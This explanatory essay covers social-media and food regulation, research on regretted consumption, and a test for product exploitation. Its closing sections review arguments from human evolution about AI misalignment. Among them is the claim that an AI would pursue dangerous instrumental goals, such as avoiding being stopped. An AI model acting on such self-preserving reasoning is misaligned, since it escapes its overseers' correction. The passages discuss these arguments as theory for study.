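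New Mexico sued Meta over child safety as well as mental health. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, much as a polluter does, and added $567 million, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta disputes the jury's verdict. (A later judgment of $25 billion against Meta in New Mexico concerns users' privacy, and Meta has said it will appeal.)

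### The settlement between Meta and the states

On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years and change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. The judge approved the agreement within hours. The table lists the main changes, as described in the Massachusetts announcement and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

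| Feature | Change for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night use | None from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Long sessions | Pauses after 15 minutes without a break, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total |
| Likes | No counts on teenagers' own posts |
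| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Personalized feed and autoplay | Prompts that offer to turn them off |

Meta must also get better at detecting users' ages and give an independent auditor wide access to its records. Most of the changes are due within four to six months of the settlement, and the age checks are due within a year, so nobody can measure their effects yet.

Several of the changes reverse features that keep people scrolling. The pauses, for example, restore some of the stopping points that infinite scroll removed. The time limits apply by default, which avoids the low uptake of "Take a Break". But in a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers averaged about 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, so a two-hour limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, who are arguably the right people to reach. South Korea's experience also suggests that blocking one activity after midnight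 gets few teenagers to sleep.

Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the night block but criticized the settlement for leaving recommendation algorithms on by default and relying on nudges and parental controls. The criticism seems fair, since those algorithms determine what teenagers see. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, complained that the settlement does not ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors, a restriction his state won in court.

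Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same rules, but some evidence supports the claim. When adults stopped using Facebook for the 2020 deactivation experiment, they spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps.

To deal with this, the settlement links Meta's obligations to its competitors'. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About 30% of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting certain protections and making matching payments, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. By early November neither company had joined.

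Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects that Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and says she found no precedent for this. She also thinks private settlements let states obtain restrictions that would violate the First Amendment if they became law, and that users cannot challenge them. TikTok has since settled with Alabama, on terms Keller considers much weaker than Meta's on product changes. Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. Other states would then be offered terms that require less of TikTok than Meta accepted.

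The payments alone are unlikely to change Meta's behaviour much. Spread over ten years, $17 billion averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). The total also doesn't increase if teenagers scroll more.

### Why the food lawsuits have gone worse

Brian Martinez sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and other companies in December 2024, blaming ultra-processed food for his type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease. A court dismissed the suit because he had said too little about what he ate. He then listed 179 products from 11 manufacturers, with rough estimates of how often he had eaten them. On 30 June 2026 the court rejected this version too and barred him from amending it again, according to *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive* (Zimmerman,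 2026).

The obstacle was proving causation. According to National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* (2026), Martinez had to show for each product that he would not have become ill without it. This is nearly impossible for somebody with a varied diet. If the 179 products had contributed equally, each would have supplied about 0.6% of the total, and removing any one of them would hardly have changed his health, even though all of them together could have made him ill.

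K.G.M. had an easier task than someone suing over ultra-processed food. She blamed only a few apps, and her jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Platforms also log what each user does, whereas few people have a record of what they ate as children. Research doesn't fill this gap because, according to National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Litigation*, most studies measure people's total intake of ultra-processed food rather than their intake of particular brands.

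San Francisco has sued nine food companies, accusing them of engineering addictive products and creating a public nuisance. The nuisance claim lets the city point to harm across the population and the burden on public health, rather than show who made one person ill. Governments have used the same approach against makers of lead paint. A federal court returned the case to a California state court in April 2026. It was still there in August, when a judge denied the city's request to be reimbursed for the legal costs of keeping it there (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*). The city still has to show that the companies caused the harm, and the broad category of ultra-processed food, which helps it describe a public problem, includes foods that may be harmless.

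### Rules about design in Europe and California

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Regulators don't have to prove that an app injured a particular person. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta could mean a single fine of about $12 billion.

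In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke this law. In July it reached a similar view of infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). In November it issued another preliminary finding about what TikTok's feed selects, saying that the more someone interacts with videos on topics such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). The preliminary findings have not yet forced any changes, because companies can respond before the Commission decides.

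The November finding has broader implications than the other two, because a platform could remove autoplay without changing its ranking formula. One way to fix the formula would be to give more weight to what users say they want than to how long they watch. For example, a depressed person may watch a video about sadness to the end without wanting ten more. A company might resist this change if it reduced viewing time, and users would have to answer enough questions for the software to learn from their answers.

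From January 2027, California's law AB 1709 will prohibit autoplay and personalized feeds for users under 16 but let them keep their accounts. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November to block it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026). They argue that the law violates Section 230 and their freedom to decide how to present posts. The argument that design is separate from content helped K.G.M. avoid Section 230. The California lawsuit will test that argument on a feature that selects content.

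### How companies adapt

A company facing a new rule looks for the cheapest way to comply, and whether that helps anyone depends on what the rule measures. Britain's levy targeted sugar, so the cheapest response was to use less of it. Chile's warnings depended on thresholds, and Nano Barahona and colleagues found that many breakfast cereals ended up just below them. A cereal that started slightly above a threshold could lose its warning with hardly any nutritional change. Manufacturers in both countries also replaced sugar with sweeteners, which lowers calories but leaves products just as sweet.

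The same problem could affect rules about apps. A ban on autoplay gives engineers a reason to find another feature that keeps people watching. AB 1709 addresses this by letting the state's attorney general add features to the list. A limit on total hours is harder to design around because it applies whatever the app does. However, teenagers can get past it with a false age or a second account.

New products can also weaken a defence that works, such as appetite-reducing drugs. In 2024 Nestlé announced a range of frozen meals for people taking these drugs, with small portions and plenty of protein. Such meals seem helpful, and so far companies seem to be accommodating the drugs' effects more than fighting them. However, a company could also test foods on people taking the drugs to find out which ones still tempt them.

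### Where defences have kept pace

Tobacco is the best example of a society reducing its use of a product that exploits people. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s. Governments achieved this over decades with taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free buildings and lawsuits. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Their payments depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell, and they immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. In rich countries, a 10% rise in price typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. Meta's settlement has no similar mechanism, because teenagers use its apps for free and the amount Meta owes doesn't increase with the time they spend scrolling.

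Cigarette companies adapted too, by selling "light" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke in the machines that measured tar. Smokers inhaled more deeply or covered the holes with their fingers, so the measurements fell much further than their exposure did. Later, e-cigarettes attracted many teenagers who might never have smoked. In American government surveys, 27.5% of high school students reported using them in 2019, but only 7.8% did in 2024.

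Restricting gambling machines worked more quickly. Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and later introduced a smaller number with compulsory loss limits. Ingeborg Lund found that people gambled less and had fewer gambling problems after the removal, and found no sign that they had switched to other games. The authorities could find and remove almost all of the machines because they were large and stood in public places.

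Cigarettes, slot machines and sugary drinks are relatively easy to control because officials can identify them and count or tax them, and because new versions take months to go on sale. Food as a whole is harder to control because nobody can abstain from it and experts disagree about which products are the problem.

Software changes much faster than the law. The states sued Meta in 2023 and settled nearly three years later, long enough for a company running 10,000 experiments a year to have completed close to 30,000. Regulators may do better with rules that don't depend on particular features, such as limits on hours or a duty to measure and reduce harm. Even then, somebody has to check that companies comply, so the auditor's access to Meta's records may matter more than any single design change.

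## What people say on reflection about what they consume

Many of the defences in the last section work only if people want protection from things they also want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed this kind of conflict in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and also want not to crave it.

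Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire should lead to action. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take any. This wish is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can reason cleverly about how to get what he wants, but "he does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*).

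Three people who take the same drug every day may feel differently about the craving. One hates it and keeps giving in, one has never thought about it, and one is glad to have it. Their purchases may be identical, so a seller cannot distinguish them by their sales records. The first person's attitude is reflective disendorsement, a considered wish not to want or not to consume something one consumes. If most people feel this way about the products that exploit them, companies may have gained control of their behaviour without changing their values.

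### How much phone use goes against people's own plans

The working paper *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) first reported the experiment in which app limits cut phone use by 22 minutes a day. It defines a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, and estimates that such problems account for 31% of participants' use of social media, browsers and YouTube, or 48 minutes a day.

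This is more than double the effect of the limits because of habit. Four to six weeks after the payments stopped, participants paid to cut down were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so using an app today seems to increase the desire to use it later. In the researchers' model, someone whose self-control problem permanently disappeared would at first cut down by about as much as the limits achieved, and then further as the habit weakened.

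The 31% estimate depends on assumptions, for example that habits fade at a constant rate. Most alternatives Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger effects. The experiment also relied on volunteers and took place early in the pandemic, though weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate.

Participants varied widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 40% wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42% wanted no change.

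People can also want less of something without wishing to be rid of it, as when someone regrets the last half hour of scrolling but is still glad the app exists. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American social media users. By comparison, estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

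### Why more viewing can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each post while it is interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability *q*. Every post also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive self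 lets go. On average, then,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term in each formula covers the posts the user views after losing interest. These posts lengthen the session and only make the user worse off. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
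| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Users view nine posts in each of the last two feeds, but benefit nine times as much from one as from the other. A company that records only viewing would rate the two feeds equally. If it kept making the original feed harder to put down, viewing would rise to ten posts and the benefit would fall to zero. If it made the feed even harder to put down, the reflective self would stop opening the app. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

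Posts that are hard to put down may also be better, so they are not always worse for the user. In the same example, if *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises, the benefit grows from 5 to about 6.5 before it starts to fall, but the company cannot see where the fall begins.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes entirely from treating behaviour as a guide to what people want. They also assume that the preferences users have on reflection are their real ones. Because the model is theoretical, it cannot show that this second assumption is right.

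### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

A company could ask its users what they want to see, which might also answer some of the European Commission's objections to TikTok's feed. Milli and colleagues simulated the result with their Twitter data by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that best matched what the person said they wanted to see.

The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's, and people felt happier reading it. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on opponents were about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

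Each person's ten tweets came from a pool of only twenty, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the one less hostile to opponents, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

So people do not disown every drive that a ranking algorithm exploits. A Facebook study that Milli and colleagues discuss found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own group than ranking by engagement did. People may be embarrassed by some group loyalties and proud of others.

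### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People can also wish a product did not exist without feeling conflicted about their own desires. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much money they would need to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to receive, for all participating students to quit together.

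| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others had the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that the average TikTok user would be $24 better off if nobody at their university used it, but $55 worse off if they quit alone. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, which counts against the idea that students simply dislike technology.

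The exact percentages are less reliable. The last two rows of the table rank the apps in opposite orders, though both are meant to show how many users would rather be without them. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without it. The choices about everyone quitting would also take effect only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and respondents in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%.

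A student in this position may be content to want TikTok, given that all their friends are on it, and object only to the situation. Their answers are good evidence that people can use a product without approving of it, but not evidence of a conflict between drives and values.

### Can reflection be wrong?

Participants in the phone experiment acted on their stated wish to scroll less, which partly addresses the concern that people say this because it sounds responsible. With no reward for doing so, 78% of those who could set limits chose ones that restricted their use, and kept them until the final weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. But that is only 20 cents a day, and the researchers had guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. The wish to use the phone less therefore seems sincere, but for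 many people it may not be very strong.

A deeper objection is that the reflective self may be just another drive. Somebody who turns down cake to look slim may be acting on a desire for status or for a mate, which is no less evolved than hunger. Frankfurt's essay has drawn related criticism. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, writes of its "self-imposed dilemmas", and the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire represents what the person really wants.

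People who reflect can weigh several drives against each other and prepare for cravings in advance. This makes their judgments better informed, but not always right. A person with anorexia may endorse eating less after long thought, even though their hunger is a much better guide to what they need.

People can also be taught to disapprove of what they consume, and the moral disapproval that leads some people to feel addicted to pornography is often taught. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which the wording and order of questions changed the preferences people expressed, and they point out that public health campaigns, such as those against smoking, try to change what people want. But a taught value can still be a person's own. One reasonable test is whether people would keep the value if they knew where it came from. Disapproval of smoking easily passes this test because the campaigns were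 right that smoking causes cancer. A Victorian boy who was horrified by masturbation because he had been taught that it causes blindness would probably have lost that horror if he had learned that it doesn't.

Sellers can exploit what people want on reflection as well as what they crave. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied American gym members who had chosen a monthly contract of over $70. The members went so rarely that they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. They overpaid because they hoped to exercise more often than they did.

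Many people approve of what they consume. Most participants in the phone experiment thought their smartphone made their life better, and 19% thought it made it worse. There is no reason to insist that the majority are mistaken, but their satisfaction is harder to interpret than other people's regret. Regret suggests that a person's values have stayed the same, whatever the product did to their behaviour. Approval may mean that the product is harmless, or that it has changed the person's values too. In the month-long chatbot trial, for instance, people who talked to the friendlier models came to want AI companionship more. A survey would find customers satisfied even if a company had changed their values to match their habits.

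### Health, looks and contraception

Even if people who give up junk food are acting on their own considered values, those values are not the same as what natural selection favours. People give up crisps to avoid diabetes, look better or feel in control, and hardly anyone does it to have more descendants. Being healthy and attractive did help our ancestors to reproduce, so the food choices people make on reflection are often also the ones that favour reproductive fitness.

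Judging contraception by evolutionary fitness gives the opposite answer to judging it by what people endorse on reflection. Lifelong contraception reduces fitness far more than overeating crisps does, because an overweight parent of four has passed on more genes than a healthy person who never has children. Yet many people who regret eating the crisps are grateful for the contraception. Weakness of will cannot explain why they use it, since couples usually decide on contraception calmly and in advance. If anything, impulse leads people to skip contraception, which is what selection would have favoured.

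Most people arguably do want children when they think about it, and surveys in many rich countries suggest that they have fewer than they would like. But the number they would like is typically about two, and couples who reach it tend to feel that their family is complete, although they could often have had several more.

When people reflect, they therefore seem to be guided by human values, such as health, self-respect and love for their families, rather than by loyalty to the evolutionary process that produced those values. These values are stable enough to restrain an appetite for months or years, but they are not completely fixed. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people across cultures organize their values around a few shared themes, including security, achievement and benevolence, but also surveys in which values differ between generations and with economic security. None of these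 changes has made people care about spreading their genes for its own sake. For example, parents who adopt an unrelated child can learn about inclusive fitness without concluding that their love is misplaced.

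## Novelty or exploitation: sorting the human failures, and what follows for AI

People regret some of their departures from what natural selection favoured and are glad of others, but how they feel about a behaviour does not show what caused it. Someone who regrets spending an evening online may have done so because an evolved drive was operating in a new environment, or because a company searched for posts that people find hard to stop looking at.

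Some writers have stated the exploitation hypothesis for consumer goods. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that in a competitive market, somebody will exploit any human weakness that offers a chance of profit. The historian David Courtwright made a similar case about addictive products in *The Age of Addiction* (2019). Neither book claims that exploitation explains most of the ways people depart from evolutionary fitness. That larger claim is still a hypothesis, and we can use the cases in the earlier sections to test it.

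### Four tests for exploitation

Four questions help identify exploitation. Does someone gain when the response gets stronger? Did someone find the stimulus by searching for whatever draws that response? Does the stimulus change when people defend themselves against it? Does the failure shrink when the exploiter goes away?

A gain counts as exploitation only if it depends on causing the response. Opticians profit from short-sightedness but don't cause it. Removing the exploiter is not a decisive test, because it usually removes the product too. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that Americans' alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to 60 or 70% as illegal sellers took over. The fall shows how much drinking depended on supply, but it is little evidence of what brewers had done to make drink more tempting. A better experiment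 keeps the product but stops the search for ways to make it more tempting. For example, when researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed, the users spent substantially less time there.

The tests sort the animal cases correctly, with the jewel beetles' beer bottles as novelty and the cuckoo chicks as exploitation.

| Case | Does somebody gain? | Found by searching? | Adapts to defences? | Shrinks without the exploiter? | Best explanation |
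|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling machines | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in Norway | Exploitation |
| Social media feeds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less use with a chronological feed | Exploitation |
| Advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to measure | Exploitation, often with small effects |
| AI companions | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell | Not tested | Probably exploitation |
| Ultra-processed food | Yes | Taste yes, energy density less so | Yes | Yes, in feeding trials | Both |
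| Pornography | Yes | Partly | Partly | Users switch sites | Both |
| Alcohol | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, under Prohibition | Both |
| Non-caloric sweeteners | Yes | No, often found by accident | Yes | Not tested | Novelty, then commerce |
| Inactivity | Indirectly | No | No | No clear exploiter | Novelty |
| Myopia | No | No | No | No exploiter | Novelty |
| Contraception | Yes | Yes, on users' behalf | Not applicable | Births rise, then fall again | People's own search |
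| Falling birth rates | Hardly anybody | No | No | No clear exploiter | Novelty and people's own search |

The category "people's own search" covers the cases from the first section that don't fit either hypothesis well. Sellers may help people search and profit from it, but people would keep searching without them.

Myopia, or short-sightedness, is the clearest human case of novelty. Light and focus guide the growth of a child's eye, and for most of human history children spent their days outdoors. In parts of East Asia, 80 to 90% of young people finishing school are now short-sighted. Mingguang He and colleagues had six schools in Guangzhou add 40 minutes of outdoor activity to each school day. Over three years, 30.4% of their pupils became short-sighted, compared with 39.5% at six other schools. Schooling probably causes much of the problem, but nobody designed school timetables by testing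 which ones harmed eyesight most.

Inactivity is similar. Resting when there was no reason to move used to save scarce calories, but machines have since removed most of the reasons to move. About 31% of adults worldwide get less exercise than the World Health Organization recommends. Car makers profit from people's wish to save effort, but they would lose nothing if their customers exercised.

Yeast produces alcohol in rotting fruit, and people brewed beer thousands of years before there were brands. But sellers now have a strong interest in heavy drinking. Aveek Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that the 4% of people in England who drank at harmful levels supplied about 23% of the industry's revenue.

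Non-caloric sweeteners began with accidents. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin in 1879 when his bread tasted sweet because he had not washed his hands after work. Michael Sveda discovered cyclamate in 1937 when a cigarette he had left on his laboratory bench tasted sweet. Companies later tested recipes containing such sweeteners, and some used them to avoid sugar taxes.

In EcoWatch's *Why You’re Evolutionarily Programed to Love Sugar*, the anthropologist Stephen Wooding gives the novelty explanation for sugar, that we now have so much of it. This explains why people can eat too much sugar, but not why a particular biscuit contains exactly the amount that tasters liked best.

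### Contraception and falling birth rates

Low fertility is probably the largest human departure from evolutionary fitness. American women now have about 1.6 children each. Each child carries half of each parent's genes, so a typical gene leaves about 0.8 copies in the next generation. After five generations at that rate, it leaves 0.8⁵, or about a third of a copy. At South Korea's 2023 rate of 0.72 children per woman, it would leave less than a hundredth. By contrast, most people who die from a bad diet have already had their children. If diet reduced the number of children by 2%, a gene would still leave 0.90 copies after five generations.

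Modern contraception cannot have started the decline in birth rates. White American women had about seven children each in 1800 and about three and a half in 1900, sixty years before the pill. Demographers usually attribute the decline to several changes that came together. Fewer children died, so parents no longer needed four or five births to raise two adults. Schooling made each child more expensive. As women gained education and paid work, they gave up more income when they had a child. Pensions made people less dependent on their children in old age.

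The recent decline is harder to explain. Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue studied the fall in American births after 2007 and found that no change in policy or the economy could account for much of it. They suspect that young adults' priorities have shifted.

Exploitation might have contributed to that shift. Children need a great deal of time and money, which companies also compete for, so as products become more tempting, people give up more by having a child. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found an effect of this kind in Brazil, where popular soap operas showed small families. When the Globo network reached a new area, women there became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. But Globo wanted viewers and gained nothing from their having fewer children. Brazilian fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to just over two in 2000, so television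 can explain only a small part of the change.

The fall in American fertility since 2007 gives a rough upper limit on how much phones and apps have contributed to the longer decline. Fertility fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007, when the first iPhone went on sale, to about 1.6 in 2024. If apps caused that entire fall, they would account for half a child out of a total decline of more than five since 1800, or less than a tenth. Their share is larger if only children who grow up are counted. If four of the seven children in 1800 reached adulthood, the decline is from 4 to about 1.6, and half a child is about a fifth of it. The true share is almost certainly lower, since apps are unlikely to be the only thing that changed after 2007.

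Contraception passes the tests for gain and for searching, since drug companies profit from it and chemists worked hard to develop it. But the chemists were looking for something couples already wanted. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions and made contraceptives hard to get. Fertility jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman within a year, then fell most of the way back by the early 1980s as people found other ways to avoid having children.

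Kaj Sotala doubts that contraception was the first thing to break the link between sex and reproduction. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he points out that people have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can use children as workers. Selection may therefore have led people to adjust the number of children they have to their circumstances. If children are more of a burden than a help in modern life, as they are for foragers, we should expect small families.

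Figures from foragers partly support him. The !Kung of southern Africa averaged about 4.7 births per woman, far more than women in rich countries today. But if 45% of those children died before adulthood, only about 2.6 survived, which is much closer to the modern figure. However, !Kung parents would have struggled to raise many more, whereas most modern couples with two children could feed six. The way people weigh family size once roughly matched what parents could manage, but it no longer does.

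### How much exploitation explains

Exploitation explains little of the human departure from fitness, but it explains much more of the harm to health. The World Health Organization attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco and 2.6 million to alcohol, and both industries have long searched for ways to sell more. It also attributes 3.7 million to excess weight, where exploitation and novelty both matter. Estimates of deaths from inactivity range from under one million to about five million a year. These totals overlap, and people smoked and drank before there were large companies, so exploitation's exact share cannot be calculated from them, but it is unlikely to be small.

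Exploitation probably explains most of the time that people regret spending. In the phone experiment that measured self-control problems, most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. A comparison with non-commercial products would be more convincing. Lichess, for example, is a chess site run by a charity without advertisements. If its users regretted their time as often as users of similar commercial games do, that would support novelty as the explanation.

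### Objections to the distinction

Exploitation works only on a proxy that can already fail, and it makes the errors larger than novelty alone would. Suppose many snacks are equally nourishing, but each looks better or worse than it is by an error that follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who comes across a new snack at random will misjudge it by about 0.8 on average, and is as likely to undervalue it as to overvalue it. If a company tests a million versions and sells the most tempting one, people will overvalue it by about 4.9. If people judged snacks twice as accurately, both figures would halve, and if they judged perfectly, the company would gain nothing.

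People can produce most of that effect without a company if they have plenty of choice. Somebody who tries 1,000 snacks and keeps eating the most tempting one will end up with an error of about 3.2, roughly two-thirds of the company's error with a thousand times as many versions.

The distinction between novelty and exploitation also depends on whether we consider one family or all of humanity. A snack company is an outsider to the family, but it is part of humanity, which built factories to supply its own taste for fat and sugar. The exploitation hypothesis is therefore useful for protecting a person from a company, but less useful for predicting what humanity as a whole will do.

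Markets also search for things that people endorse. Scientific American's *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers*, an essay by biologists, places social media in a long history of technologies that fulfil evolved desires, such as homes that keep out the wind and snow. A heated bedroom in January is more comfortable than anything our ancestors slept in, and builders profit from our liking for it, but hardly anybody wishes they liked it less. The tests can show that somebody searched for a response, but whether the search was exploitation depends on whose goal we compare it with. Contraceptives, for example, serve the customers' own goals but reduce the spread of their genes.

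### The case for the evolution analogy

AI researchers mostly debate novelty and people's own search, and say little about exploiters. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as arguing that knowing which process shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. On this argument, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

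Sucralose illustrates the reasoning best. Many different preferences would have led our ancestors to the same ripe fruit, including one for energy and one for a sweet taste. These preferences led to the same behaviour until people learned enough chemistry to produce the taste without the energy, which many turned out to want. Training could likewise leave an AI with any of many preferences that produce helpful behaviour today. They would lead to different behaviour only once the AI was capable enough to satisfy them in new ways.

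The book also imagines aliens who study early humans and work out that we crave fat, sugar and salt. They might predict that we would one day eat bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but probably not ice cream. *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* reports that the dish is surprisingly good. One reply to the post is that bad predictions about taste do not show that taste is unpredictable, only that people should put more work into predicting it. Hanson similarly doubts that we can learn nothing from past selection or training about what a mind will want. Defenders answer that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable.

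They can also answer that the details may not matter. According to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, many different final goals would lead an AI to pursue the same dangerous intermediate ones. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being hit by a truck even if it doesn't fear death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards. If so, people could know that an AI was dangerous without knowing what its equivalent of ice cream would be.

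### The case against it

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that human evolution went wrong for reasons that do not apply to AI. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Almost everything an animal learned died with it until humans began to pass on knowledge through culture. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope argues that to repeat this, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective makes no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

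Pope also objects to describing ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. A child born today has a new brain that learns from today's world, including its ice cream. People therefore learn to value ice cream because eating it rewards them, rather than by misapplying values learned on the savannah. If that is right, the practical lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do.

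That is harder than it sounds, because developers often do not know what mistakes their reward models make. Training has also changed since Pope wrote. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at great length, so a model can try many approaches within a single task before anyone sees the result. This is slightly closer to Pope's conditions but still far from meeting them, because these models start from human writing and developers can correct them between versions.

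In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell calculates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. If intelligence tended to lead species away from reproduction, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that stopped having children. He also notes that contraception is ancient, with forms of condom going back at least 5,000 years.

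A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that selection depends on a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than others have will spread to everybody, even if every copy slightly reduces the fertility of the whole species and the population shrinks. By that standard, a person who could raise six children and chooses to have one is doing badly, however many humans there are. The objection seems right about how selection works, but Cannell is still right that human intelligence has not so far caused anything like extinction.

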